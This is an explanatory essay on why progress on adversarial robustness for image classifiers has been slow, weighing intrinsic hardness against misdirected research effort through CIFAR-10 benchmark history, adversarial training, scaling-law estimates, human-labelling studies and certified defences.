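# Intrinsic hardness and misdirected effort as explanations for slow progress on adversarial robustness

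## The robustness problem and the two explanations for its slow progress

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-studied cases involve image classifiers, which assign pictures labels such as "cat" or "ship". In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini shows a photograph of a tabby cat that a leading classifier labels correctly with 88% confidence. After a change to the pixels that people can hardly see, the same classifier labels the picture as guacamole with 99% confidence. Carlini says nobody has a reason to cause this particular error, but the same method produces errors in settings that matter.

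Researchers reported in 2013 that deep neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. By Carlini's count, more than nine thousand papers on the problem followed over the next ten years, with very limited progress. One broad explanation is intrinsic hardness, meaning that properties of the problem would have slowed any research community. The other is misdirected effort, meaning that the same people and money would have achieved much more with better aims or incentives.

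### Why tiny changes can fool a classifier

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an early account of the mechanism, starting with the simplest kind of classifier, a linear one. A linear classifier multiplies each of the *n* numbers in an image by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose an attacker can change each number by at most a small amount ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε to each number with a positive weight and subtracts ε from each number with a negative weight. The score then rises by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. A larger image has a larger *n*, but each change is no more visible, so many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the score. Random noise of the same size doesn't have this effect because its changes mostly cancel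 out.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes how the network's error changes with each input number and moves every number by ε in the direction that increases the error. Changing each number by 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to alter a network's label for a picture from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

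They also tried to defend against the attack, which fooled one network 89.4% of the time on pictures of handwritten digits at a much larger ε of 0.25. Training a network of the same kind on attacked digits cut that rate to 17.9%, while training on digits with random noise left it between 86% and 91%. But when later researchers trained networks against this one-step attack at large ε, the networks had no resistance to an attack that took several steps.

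### What counts as robust

Any claim that a model is robust depends on a threat model, which is a description of the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge, and the changes the attacker may make to the input. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could prove the claim wrong. In the standard problem for images, the attacker wants the model to give any wrong label, knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and may change every pixel slightly.

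The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. Most of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as frog, truck and airplane. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Since an image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, the attacker may move each value up or down by up to eight levels.

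Two scores summarise a model's performance:

- **Clean accuracy** is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly.
- **Robust accuracy** is the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget.

Ideally, robust accuracy would count the pictures for which no permitted change causes an error, but Carlini and colleagues note that computing this exactly is usually intractable. Researchers instead count the pictures still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried, so a reported robust accuracy is an upper limit. A better attack can lower it, and a weak attack makes a poor defence look good.

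For this reason they insist on adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs against a particular defence, knowing how it works. Off-the-shelf attacks were tuned against older defences and may fail against a new one for reasons unrelated to robustness. A common example is a defence that scrambles the gradient, the information most attacks follow. The harmful changes still exist, but the attack no longer finds them. To compare models, researchers mostly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and the public leaderboard RobustBench records the results.

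### Adversarial training as a formula

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from inputs attacked afresh at each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it in the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\, W_{\theta}(x,y), \qquad W_{\theta}(x,y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

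Here *x* is a picture, *y* its correct label and 𝒟 the distribution that such pairs come from. The model's parameters θ are the numbers that training adjusts. The attacker adds the perturbation δ to the picture, and 𝒮 is the set of perturbations within the budget. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is, *W* is the largest loss the attacker can cause on a given picture, and 𝔼 is the average over pictures.

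The right-hand part describes the attacker, who picks the permitted change that maximizes the loss. The left-hand part describes training, which adjusts the parameters to minimize the average of this worst-case loss. Ordinary training is the same formula with δ fixed at zero. If the worst-case loss on a picture is small enough, no attack within the budget can succeed on it.

That guarantee holds only if someone finds the true worst case, and no practical method is certain to. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one step:

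$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives the direction in which the loss rises for each colour value. The sign function sgn keeps that direction and discards the gradient's size, and α sets how far to move. The projection Π pulls any value that has left the budget back to its edge. On CIFAR-10 they trained with seven steps of two levels each and a budget of eight levels. If a colour value is originally 100, starts at 103 and keeps moving up, it goes to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108.

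To test how close this comes to the true worst case, the team restarted the search from 100,000 random points for a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The team took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better, but granted that isolated worse points could exist.

The resulting CIFAR-10 network was 87.3% accurate on clean images and 45.8% accurate under the strongest attack Mądry and colleagues tried. The same design reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training. They called the robustness "still far from satisfactory", but they expected larger networks to improve it and concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach".

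### The gap that needs explaining

The best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is close to 100%, but the best robust accuracy in 2024 was 74% (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*).

The gap has barely moved since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers and found a top robust accuracy of 75.28%. Under attack, that model still misclassified about a quarter of the test set. Its accuracy on normal images was 93.6%, about six points below the 99.50% of the best ordinary classifier.

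### Four possible reasons

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four mutually exclusive reasons why every known classifier might be vulnerable:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
3. The available data would be enough, but finding one takes too much computation.
4. Researchers have not yet found the right algorithm.

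The search for a robust classifier is hopeless if none exists. Bubeck and colleagues count human vision as evidence that one does, since people seem to be robust classifiers with a low error rate. This is good evidence, but Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people classify only about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, because some of the altered pictures no longer fit their original label. Human vision also developed through long evolution and years of seeing, so it doesn't show how much data or computation a machine would need.

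A shortage of data or computation would also be intrinsic hardness, because researchers could not remove it by changing how they work. Bubeck and colleagues favoured computation as the explanation, and proved that robust learning is intractable for one artificial task under a standard model of learning algorithms. Intrinsic hardness could also mean that robust classifiers exist but only at lower accuracy, because the most accurate models depend on features of a picture that small changes can destroy.

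Either explanation could account for the missing algorithm. The idea may be difficult enough to need decades of good work, or effort may have been misdirected because researchers were looking in the wrong place or could not tell a working idea from a broken one.

### Three kinds of misdirected effort

**Flawed evaluation.** Researchers who test a defence with weak attacks report robustness it doesn't have, and others then build on their results. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks later bypassed over 50 defences from leading venues. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) partly blames the difficulty of proper evaluation and a shortage of qualified reviewers. Each big machine-learning conference was receiving between 50 and 100 defence papers, so a few would reach only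 reviewers who could not spot the flawed evaluation.

The last cause Carlini gives is that researchers are rewarded for small or overstated results. An author who has spent six months on a defence gains nothing by breaking it, since a negative result is hard to publish. Carlini doubts that anyone cheats on purpose, but strong attacks take time and no one requires them. Reviewers also tended to reject papers that claimed protection only under a restricted threat model, which favoured sweeping claims that turned out to be false. *Security of Machine Learning* (Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, 2022) summarises a 2022 seminar at which Antonio Emanuele Cinà and Maura Pintor said that pressure to "publish or perish" had led the field to value numbers over quality.

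More recently, *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that a surprising attack is easier to publish than an incremental improvement to a defence. These claims are mostly judgements by people in the field, and none is based on data about how reviewers decided. They also support the charge of overstatement better than the charge of smallness, because they suggest that modest, careful defence papers were too hard to publish.

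The field may have spent its effort on a problem that was too hard or that mattered too little. Carlini suggests it may have been too much to ask defenders to withstand an attacker who has full access to the model and can alter any pixel. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues conceded that limits on pixel changes match real threats poorly, but they defended the problem as a precise and useful exercise, because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still recommend well-defined problems of this kind for scientific work, though they describe the pixel-change problem as largely unsolved after a decade.

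The complaint that the problem was too hard partly supports both explanations. The problem is intrinsically hard, but researchers chose to make it the standard one.

### Carlini's 2022 talk

Carlini argued for combining the explanations on 19 June 2022 at the ArtofRobust Workshop (2022), a meeting on robustness in computer vision. *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (Carlini, 2022), the slides for the talk, compares the progress of image generation between 2014 and 2022 with the state of robustness research over about the same period. Carlini first explains why robustness research had gone so badly by saying "Defenses are really hard," then adds on the next slide, "That can't be all though."

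Carlini supports the second slide by comparing the field with cryptography, another hard security problem, where a few years of work had produced a cipher that Carlini calls "basically perfect". After more than six years, researchers on adversarial examples were still publishing defences "broken by undergrads". Difficulty would explain why good defences are rare, but not why researchers kept publishing bad ones when a student could show that they failed.

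Carlini credited the field with learning how to evaluate defences correctly, at least among researchers who try hard, and with surprising results in certified robustness, where a proof rules out any successful attack within a given budget. He also discussed the choice of problem. His slides list three aims for the research: robustness in general, robustness against the worst possible attack, and robustness against practical attacks. Under the last of these he asked, "Who even is the adversary here?", and he then called for more attacks and defences on practical systems.

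### What each version predicts

The versions lead to different expectations, which evidence can check.

| Version | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| *Intrinsic hardness* | |
| No robust classifier exists | Robust accuracy stops at a ceiling whatever the data or computation, and people meet a similar ceiling |
| Too little data | More training data raises robust accuracy, even where clean accuracy no longer needs it |
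| Too little computation | Larger models and longer training raise robust accuracy; cheap methods stall even with plenty of data |
| Accurate models need fragile features | Gains in robust accuracy cost clean accuracy |
| *Misdirected effort* | |
| Flawed evaluation | Claimed gains vanish when others re-test them with adaptive attacks |
| Rewards for small or overstated results | Papers multiply while the best confirmed result barely moves, and known mistakes recur |
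| Wrong choice of problem | Progress is faster on problems posed differently, or success on the standard problem gives little protection against real attackers |

Some of these expectations are weak tests of which explanation is right. If good defences were impossible, published defences would also fail on re-testing, because only those tested without the right attack would have been published. Failed defences are therefore evidence of misdirected effort mainly when the mistakes were avoidable. Carlini complained of such mistakes in 2020, saying that the latest defences had failed in basically the same way as earlier ones, after the flaw was well known. The effect of more data is also ambiguous, because if it raises robust accuracy, then data was a limit, but researchers might have found that out sooner with better-aimed work.

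Both explanations can be true at once, and each problem can make the other worse. When real gains are rare, a larger share of claimed gains will be errors, and when testing is weak, those errors draw researchers away from the few ideas that work. Researchers still dispute how much progress the wasted effort prevented. If robust classifiers need far more computation than is available, better research habits would have prevented many bad papers but raised robust accuracy only a little. If the main obstacle is a missing algorithm that careful work would have found, those habits might have raised robust accuracy substantially.

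## Where the gains on the CIFAR-10 benchmark came from

Between 2017 and 2024, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255 rose from 44% to 74%. Much of that rise came when researchers added data and computation, as intrinsic hardness would predict. But for long stretches, the best confirmed score hardly moved while papers on new methods kept appearing, which points to misdirected effort.

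### The record

The scores come from RobustBench, whose maintainers lower a model's AutoAttack score when a stronger attack succeeds. In April 2026 the top entry was still the 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues, at 73.71%. Bunzel's study, published three months later, covers 98 CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard, none newer than 2024. This may mean that progress has stopped, or only that researchers no longer submit models.

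The 75.28% that Bunzel gives as the highest score is the AutoAttack score of the same 2024 model with MeanSparse, an add-on that Amini and colleagues fitted after training. An attack that works around the add-on's effect on the gradient lowers the score to 73.10%, slightly below what the model scored without the add-on, so RobustBench ranks the version with MeanSparse second.

The table gives some of the main results. In a name like WideResNet-70-16, the first number is the network's depth in layers and the second is its width as a multiple of a basic version's.

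| Year | Robust accuracy | Network | Training pictures beyond CIFAR-10's own 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.04% | WideResNet-34-10 | None |
| 2019 | 59.53% | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 unlabelled photographs |
| 2020 | 57.14% | WideResNet-70-16 | None |
| 2020 | 65.87% | WideResNet-70-16 | Extra photographs |
| 2021 | 66.10% | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated pictures |
| 2023 | 70.69% | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated pictures |
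| 2023 | 71.07% | Redesigned WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated pictures |
| 2024 | 73.71% | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated pictures |

Four of these models share the WideResNet-70-16 design, which allows a breakdown of the 29.7-point rise, though only a rough one because training details also changed. Better training and larger networks raised the score from 44.04% to 57.14% without extra images, a gain of 13.1 points. With the same design, generated images then raised it to 66.10%, and better generated images raised it to 70.69%, a further 13.6 points in total. The last 3 points came from a larger network, more images and a better balance between the two.

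Increasing network size alone has helped modestly. In 2021, trained on the same 100 million generated images, a WideResNet-28-10 with 36 million parameters reached 63.38% and a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million reached 66.10%. Redesigning the network helped less. The 2023 model by Peng and colleagues beat the previous record by 0.38 points.

### Early stopping and the gains credited to new methods

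After Mądry and colleagues published their version of adversarial training, other researchers proposed many variants. The best known, TRADES (Zhang and colleagues, 2019), penalises a model when its answer on an attacked picture differs from its answer on the original. TRADES scored 53.08% on RobustBench, nine points above the 2017 model, and researchers generally considered this a substantial advance in method.

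Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found a simpler source for most of that gain. In ordinary deep learning, practitioners train for as long as they can because accuracy on new pictures tends to keep improving. In adversarial training, the network starts to get worse at resisting attacks on test pictures soon after the first planned cut in the learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the parameters), even as it keeps improving on its training pictures. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% and fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

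The TRADES result depended on this effect. Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.6% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack, using a version of the network saved partway through training. When Rice and colleagues ran the TRADES code to the end, it fell to 49.4%. They then trained the same network design with plain adversarial training, kept the best version from partway through, and measured 57.7% under the same attack. They concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains from new algorithms.

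Choosing the best version by its test score is a form of cheating, since the test set should play no part in training. To check that this didn't explain the result, they set aside 1,000 training pictures and used them to decide when to stop training. A small network then reached 53.1%, compared with 53.3% when they chose by test score.

This is good evidence of misdirected effort. The TRADES model was as robust as reported, but the researchers had compared it with a baseline that had trained for too long. They therefore credited the new loss function with a gain that stopping the baseline's training earlier would also have produced. Other teams then built on that function. Correcting the mistake required only a plot of test accuracy during training, with no new theory or equipment.

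The same experiments also suggest a shortage of data. A network that resists attacks on pictures it has seen, but not on new ones, is behaving like one trained on too few examples. Rice and colleagues tried several standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights, cutting squares out of pictures and blending pictures together, but none worked better alone than early stopping. Only adding 500,000 unlabelled pictures clearly improved on early stopping, and combining the two took the small network from 53.3% to 59.8%.

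Since 2020, new methods have brought only small gains when researchers used only CIFAR-10's own images. The 2020 result under this restriction was 57.14%. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports 60.07% with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The best RobustBench entry that lists neither extra nor generated images dates from 2024 and scores 58.09%. The gain since 2020 is therefore about one to three points.

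New training methods are still being published. In *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) blend the network's parameters from one pass through the data with those from the next, to try to prevent the overfitting that Rice and colleagues described. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) improves on the best earlier fast method by 0.46 points, reaching 50.45% on a small network. It aims to train networks with less compute, so the low score doesn't mean the method failed.

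*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a gain of 4.99 points from an add-on to a small network, measured with the paper's own set of attacks. Another 2026 add-on that the paper uses for comparison scores 48.10% under AutoAttack on a WideResNet-34-10. TRADES had scored 53.08% on the same architecture seven years earlier. An add-on's score depends on the strength of the model it is added to, so this comparison isn't quite fair, but it shows how a paper can report an improvement while staying far below the record.

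### Extra photographs

The first large gain from data came in 2019. A theorem about an artificial task had suggested that robust learning needs many more examples than ordinary learning. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) asked whether those examples need labels. They reasoned that robustness mostly means giving the same answer for a picture and slightly altered versions of it, and checking this does not require knowing the right answer.

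Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10's labelled pictures.
2. Use it to label 500,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 itself was drawn.
3. Run adversarial training, with the TRADES loss, on both sets together.

The resulting model had 62.5% accuracy under the paper's strongest attack, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the extra pictures. AutoAttack later lowered the 62.5% to 59.53%. Ordinary training on the same pictures in the third step gave 96.4% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy, so the extra data helps only when the model is also trained to resist attacks.

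The labels on the extra pictures mattered little. On a set of photographs of house numbers, using the true labels added at most one point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reached a similar conclusion the same year and reported a 4-point gain over the previous best on CIFAR-10, using pictures that nobody had sorted for relevance.

### Generated pictures

The creators of the 80 Million Tiny Images collection later withdrew it because it contained offensive images. In 2021 researchers found that images made by a generative model could replace it. The kind of model that worked was a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and can make a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

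*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* tested how much the generator matters by changing only the source of the added images and keeping the network and training method fixed. Images from a diffusion model raised robust accuracy by 6.29 points, compared with 1.55 for BigGAN and 1.07 for VDVAE, two older kinds of generator. Training on a million generated images alone even worked better than training on the 50,000 real ones alone.

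Later in 2021, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* reported 66.10%, which was 8.96 points above the best earlier result without external data and about the same as results with extra real photographs. In 2023, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, by Wang and colleagues, raised the score to 70.69% with the same network design and half as many generated images. The 4.6-point gain can fairly be attributed to a newer diffusion model.

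These results suggest that the field's shortage of data was at least partly a shortage of method. The diffusion models had learned from the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures as the classifiers, so whatever the generated pictures taught about robustness came from that training set and the assumptions built into the generator. Adversarial training on its own had failed to extract it. Researchers had lacked a way to learn from 50,000 pictures a good description of what such pictures look like, until people working on a different problem developed one.

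### How far more data and computation could go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how much further this approach could take the score. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million generated pictures. They used seven generators of different quality, which they measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures on which lower is better and zero is perfect. In all they made more than 230 training runs and fitted a formula to the results. In slightly simplified notation it is:

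$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+F)^{\gamma}$$

Here *L* is the loss on test pictures, a combined measure of error on clean and attacked pictures. *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training pictures and *F* is their FID. The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, which shrinks as the network grows. The second is the loss due to limited data. The third depends only on the quality of the training pictures, so it remains however large the network and the data set become. The fitted values are *A* = 6.69, *B* = 9.89, *E* = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28 and γ = 0.16.

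For the largest network in the study, with 316 million parameters, and 100 million images from the best generator, whose FID was 1.65, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56, which total 0.73. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss into robust accuracy with a linear formula, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × *L*, which gives about 71%. An infinite network and data set would remove the first two terms and raise the predicted accuracy to 84%. If the images were also perfect, only *E* would remain, and the predicted ceiling is 90%.

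The formula's small exponents, α and β, also explain why progress is slow. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues' record model used a little over 10<sup>21</sup> arithmetic operations. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10<sup>30</sup>, even with unlimited perfect pictures, which is roughly 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

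The estimate requires the formula to hold across nine more orders of magnitude, so the exact figure is unreliable. The ceiling is somewhat more reliable, because a different formula fitted to the same experiments gives a similar one. Its floor is 0.52 instead of 0.48, which the same conversion turns into a ceiling of about 87%. But both formulas describe one family of networks trained in one way, so they predict what that approach would achieve at greater scale and can't rule out a better one. Bartoldson and colleagues draw the same conclusion and call for more efficient algorithms and architectures.

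They also found that earlier work had wasted some computation. The 2023 record model was too large for the number of images it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third of its size, trained on more images, scored 71.59%, almost a point higher. Better allocation accounted for about one point of their three-point gain, and more computation accounted for the other two.

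Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) had reached a similar view from 320 models in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. They fitted a simpler rule, that the best robust accuracy is proportional to computation raised to the power 0.01. Under this rule, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 1.023, so a model at 60% would rise to about 61.4%. Their study used at most one million generated images, so much of the added computation went into larger networks and more attack steps rather than new data. This may make scaling look less effective than it is.

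In their comparison of design choices, results without generated pictures varied widely with the loss function and with whether the researchers averaged the network's parameters over time. With generated pictures, those choices mattered less and network size mattered more. Many of the published methods may therefore have partly compensated for a lack of training pictures. Debenedetti and colleagues also found some of the top-performing techniques hard to reproduce exactly. They suspected that the techniques were sensitive to small changes in the training setup, in which case some of the gains credited to methods came from one laboratory's settings.

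### The study of human performance

Every picture in the test is meant to have a right answer, so a predicted ceiling of 90% needs an explanation. Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some attacked pictures no longer matched their labels. They took the 2,629 test pictures that AutoAttack had made their best model misclassify, and asked three people to label the attacked versions and then the originals.

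The three averaged about 64% on the attacked pictures, roughly 25% lower than on the originals. If people would also have been right on all 7,371 pictures the model got right, their accuracy over the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the ceiling from the scaling formula.

The team then counted a picture as valid if at least two of four raters (three people and the AI model GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid, about 7% of the full test set. In some, the object had become unrecognisable. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network, because the attack had in effect drawn a different animal or vehicle.

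The often-quoted figure of 10% is thus the average human error, which includes some mistakes unrelated to the attack. The raters also got more than a tenth of the unaltered originals wrong, which isn't surprising for blurry pictures 32 pixels wide. The count of 727 is a better estimate of how many labels the attack invalidated. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed those 727 pictures, their model's score rose to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Invalid pictures therefore make the problem look harder than it is, but removing them still leaves a gap of 17 points between the model and humans.

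The study is small, and its three raters all belonged to the research team and knew the ten classes well. The human score may also agree with the formula's ceiling partly by luck, because the pictures came from attacks on one particular model. Attacks on a more robust model might produce more pictures that no longer match their original labels, which would lower the human score.

### Whether human vision shows that robustness is possible

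Bubeck and colleagues argued that a robust classifier must exist because people are robust classifiers. In the human study, people did much better than the best network on the same pictures, which seems to support this argument, but the attacker had designed those pictures to fool the network. Measuring robust accuracy the way researchers do for machines requires an attack designed against the classifier under test, and nobody can compute a gradient through a person's visual system.

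GPT-4 labelled 44% of the 2,629 pictures correctly, which translates to a score of 85.31% under the method that gives people 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that this doesn't make GPT-4 more robust than their own model, because nobody had attacked GPT-4. The same caution applies to the human score, which only shows that people resist attacks aimed at a different system, as many unprotected models also do to some degree.

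Other studies have found attacks that work on people. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) showed that pictures altered to fool networks also lowered human accuracy when people saw them only briefly, though people with enough time were generally unaffected. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) fooled people with small changes to high-resolution photographs, and extra viewing time didn't always prevent the mistakes. They found it easier to fool people with changes designed to fool a robust network. Guo and colleagues (2022) found that neurons in the visual systems of primates are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

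The argument from human vision still holds in a weaker form. People can recognise the object in most CIFAR-10 pictures after an attack within the budget, so the information needed for a correct answer is usually still there. This counts against the view that no classifier could do well on the benchmark. It doesn't establish that some classifier could score 96% against an attacker who knows everything about it, because no one has tested a person under those conditions.

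### A certified defence from an off-the-shelf diffusion model

Diffusion models also changed certified robustness, the branch of the field that seeks provable guarantees. Its main technique, randomised smoothing, classifies thousands of copies of a picture, each with random noise added, and takes a majority vote. A small change to the picture can shift the vote only slightly. If the winning label is far enough ahead, a theorem by Cohen and colleagues (2019) gives a distance within which no change to the picture can change the winner.

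The guarantees cover small Euclidean distances, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. On CIFAR-10, changing every value by 8/255 gives a distance of about 1.74, while most certified results are for distances of 1 or less.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy pictures, so for several years researchers trained special ones. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a publicly available diffusion model to clean each noisy copy in a single step, then passed it to a publicly available classifier. They trained nothing, and they write that the approach "requires no new technical ideas". The method takes fewer than 15 lines of code. On ImageNet it compared with the best earlier certified defences as follows:

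| Distance | Best earlier certified accuracy | With the diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.0% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| 1.5 | 39.8% | 38.1% |
| 2.0 | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 23.4% | 13.1% |

Carlini's slides for the 2022 talk presented the result as a contest between "six years of researchers" and "one diffusion model". The table supports that framing only at short distances. Guarantees at longer distances need heavier noise, and Carlini and colleagues suggest that a diffusion model cleaning a very noisy picture tends to invent details, sometimes those of a different object.

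The advantage on CIFAR-10 was smaller. Even after some extra training of the classifier, certified accuracy at a distance of 0.5 was 65.5%, against 63.4% for the best earlier defence, and at 1.0 the older defences did better. The classifier had also been trained on a much larger collection of photographs before CIFAR-10. With a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, the off-the-shelf method reached 55.7% at a distance of 0.5, below several earlier defences. Briefly training that classifier on cleaned-up pictures raised the figure to 63.8%, above the earlier results without outside data. Later work has extended the approach. *DiffSmooth* (2023), for example, adds a second round of smoothing, which takes little compute, after the cleaning step.

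### What the borrowed gains imply

The largest gains in both branches of the field came from generative modelling, whose researchers were mostly trying to make better pictures. The timing partly defends robustness researchers against the charge of misdirected effort, because they couldn't have borrowed these tools much sooner and they used good ones quickly once they appeared. Older generators had added only a point or so to robust accuracy in the 2021 comparison. For certified defences, Lee combined smoothing with a diffusion model in 2021 and reached only 41% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a distance of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues think the diffusion models of the time were probably not good enough.

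One experiment suggests that people designing defences might have built part of the tool themselves, with a simple change to training. Earlier teams had trained a separate cleaning model for each level of noise. When Carlini and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, a standard classifier recognised 60.1% of the pictures the model had cleaned of moderate noise. Training a single model on three noise levels raised this to 68.1%, and training on the full range used for diffusion models raised it to 72.3%.

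Two other large gains were available almost from the start. Early stopping added about 8 points and required no new technique. Extra photographs added nearly 9 points on the WideResNet-70-16, and they came from a collection older than CIFAR-10. With better research habits, the field might have had both gains in 2018 and come close to the 65.87% it reached in 2020. By that estimate, misdirected effort delayed progress on this benchmark by about two years. It explains much less of what happened after 2020, when the score rose mainly with the quality and quantity of generated images, and each further point took far more computation than the last.

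## Whether robust learning needs more data

Extra training images account for nearly half of the rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. That fits intrinsic hardness if every possible learner would have needed them, but fits less well if adversarial training simply makes poor use of the images it has. Theorists study the question through sample complexity, the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. In 2018 they proved that robust learning needs many more examples than ordinary learning on one artificial task. In 2026 they proved that in the worst case it needs at most a constant factor more. These results are compatible because the first concerns a single task and the second concerns the worst case.

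### The two-Gaussian model

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed a very simple task with two classes, +1 and −1. The centre of class +1 is a list of *d* numbers, θ, which the learner doesn't know, and the centre of class −1 is −θ. Each example is a class centre plus random noise:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g, \qquad \lVert\theta\rVert = \sqrt{d}, \qquad \sigma \approx d^{1/4}$$

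Here *y* is the class, *g* is a list of *d* independent numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, and σ sets the size of the noise. Since θ has length √*d*, its coordinates are about 1 in size. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so *d* = 3,072. The noise on each coordinate is then about 7.4, more than seven times the signal.

One example is still enough to train a decent ordinary classifier. The learner takes *yx* as its estimate of θ. To classify a new input, it multiplies the input by this estimate coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, predicting class +1 if the total is positive. The signal contributes about 3,072 to the total. The noise terms mostly cancel, but they leave a random positive or negative amount, typically about 3,100 in size, so the classifier is right about 84% of the time. Halving the noise raises this above 99.9%.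 The theorem sets the noise at a multiple of *d*<sup>1/4</sup> small enough to give 99% accuracy from one example.

Suppose an attacker may change each coordinate by up to ε. The best attack on a linear classifier lowers the total by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The noise in the estimate no longer cancels, because the attacker uses the sign of each weight to choose the direction of each change. With one example, the weights have an average absolute value of about 6, so a change of 1/6 per coordinate removes the whole signal. If the learner knew θ exactly, the attacker would need a change of about 1, enough to move a class centre to the midpoint between the classes.

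Averaging *n* examples divides the noise in the estimate by √*n*. The noise falls to the size of the signal when 7.4/√*n* = 1, or *n* ≈ 55, which is √*d*. The average weight is then about 1.2, and the attacker needs a change of about 0.86. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar derivation for general *d*. The attack on the estimate's noise reduces the signal, *d*, by about ε*d* × *d*<sup>1/4</sup>/√*n*. This reduction must stay below *d*, so *n* > ε²√*d*.

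Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learner, whatever its design or computing power, can do much better than the one that averages. They assume that θ is random. After a few examples, the learner's best guess of θ is close to zero in every coordinate, so it fits within the attacker's budget. The attacker subtracts this guess from inputs of class +1 and adds it to inputs of class −1. Given the examples the learner has seen, the two classes are then indistinguishable, and no rule can do better than chance. The attack works whenever *n* is below a constant times ε²√*d*/log *d*, so the estimate of √*d* is correct up to a logarithmic factor.

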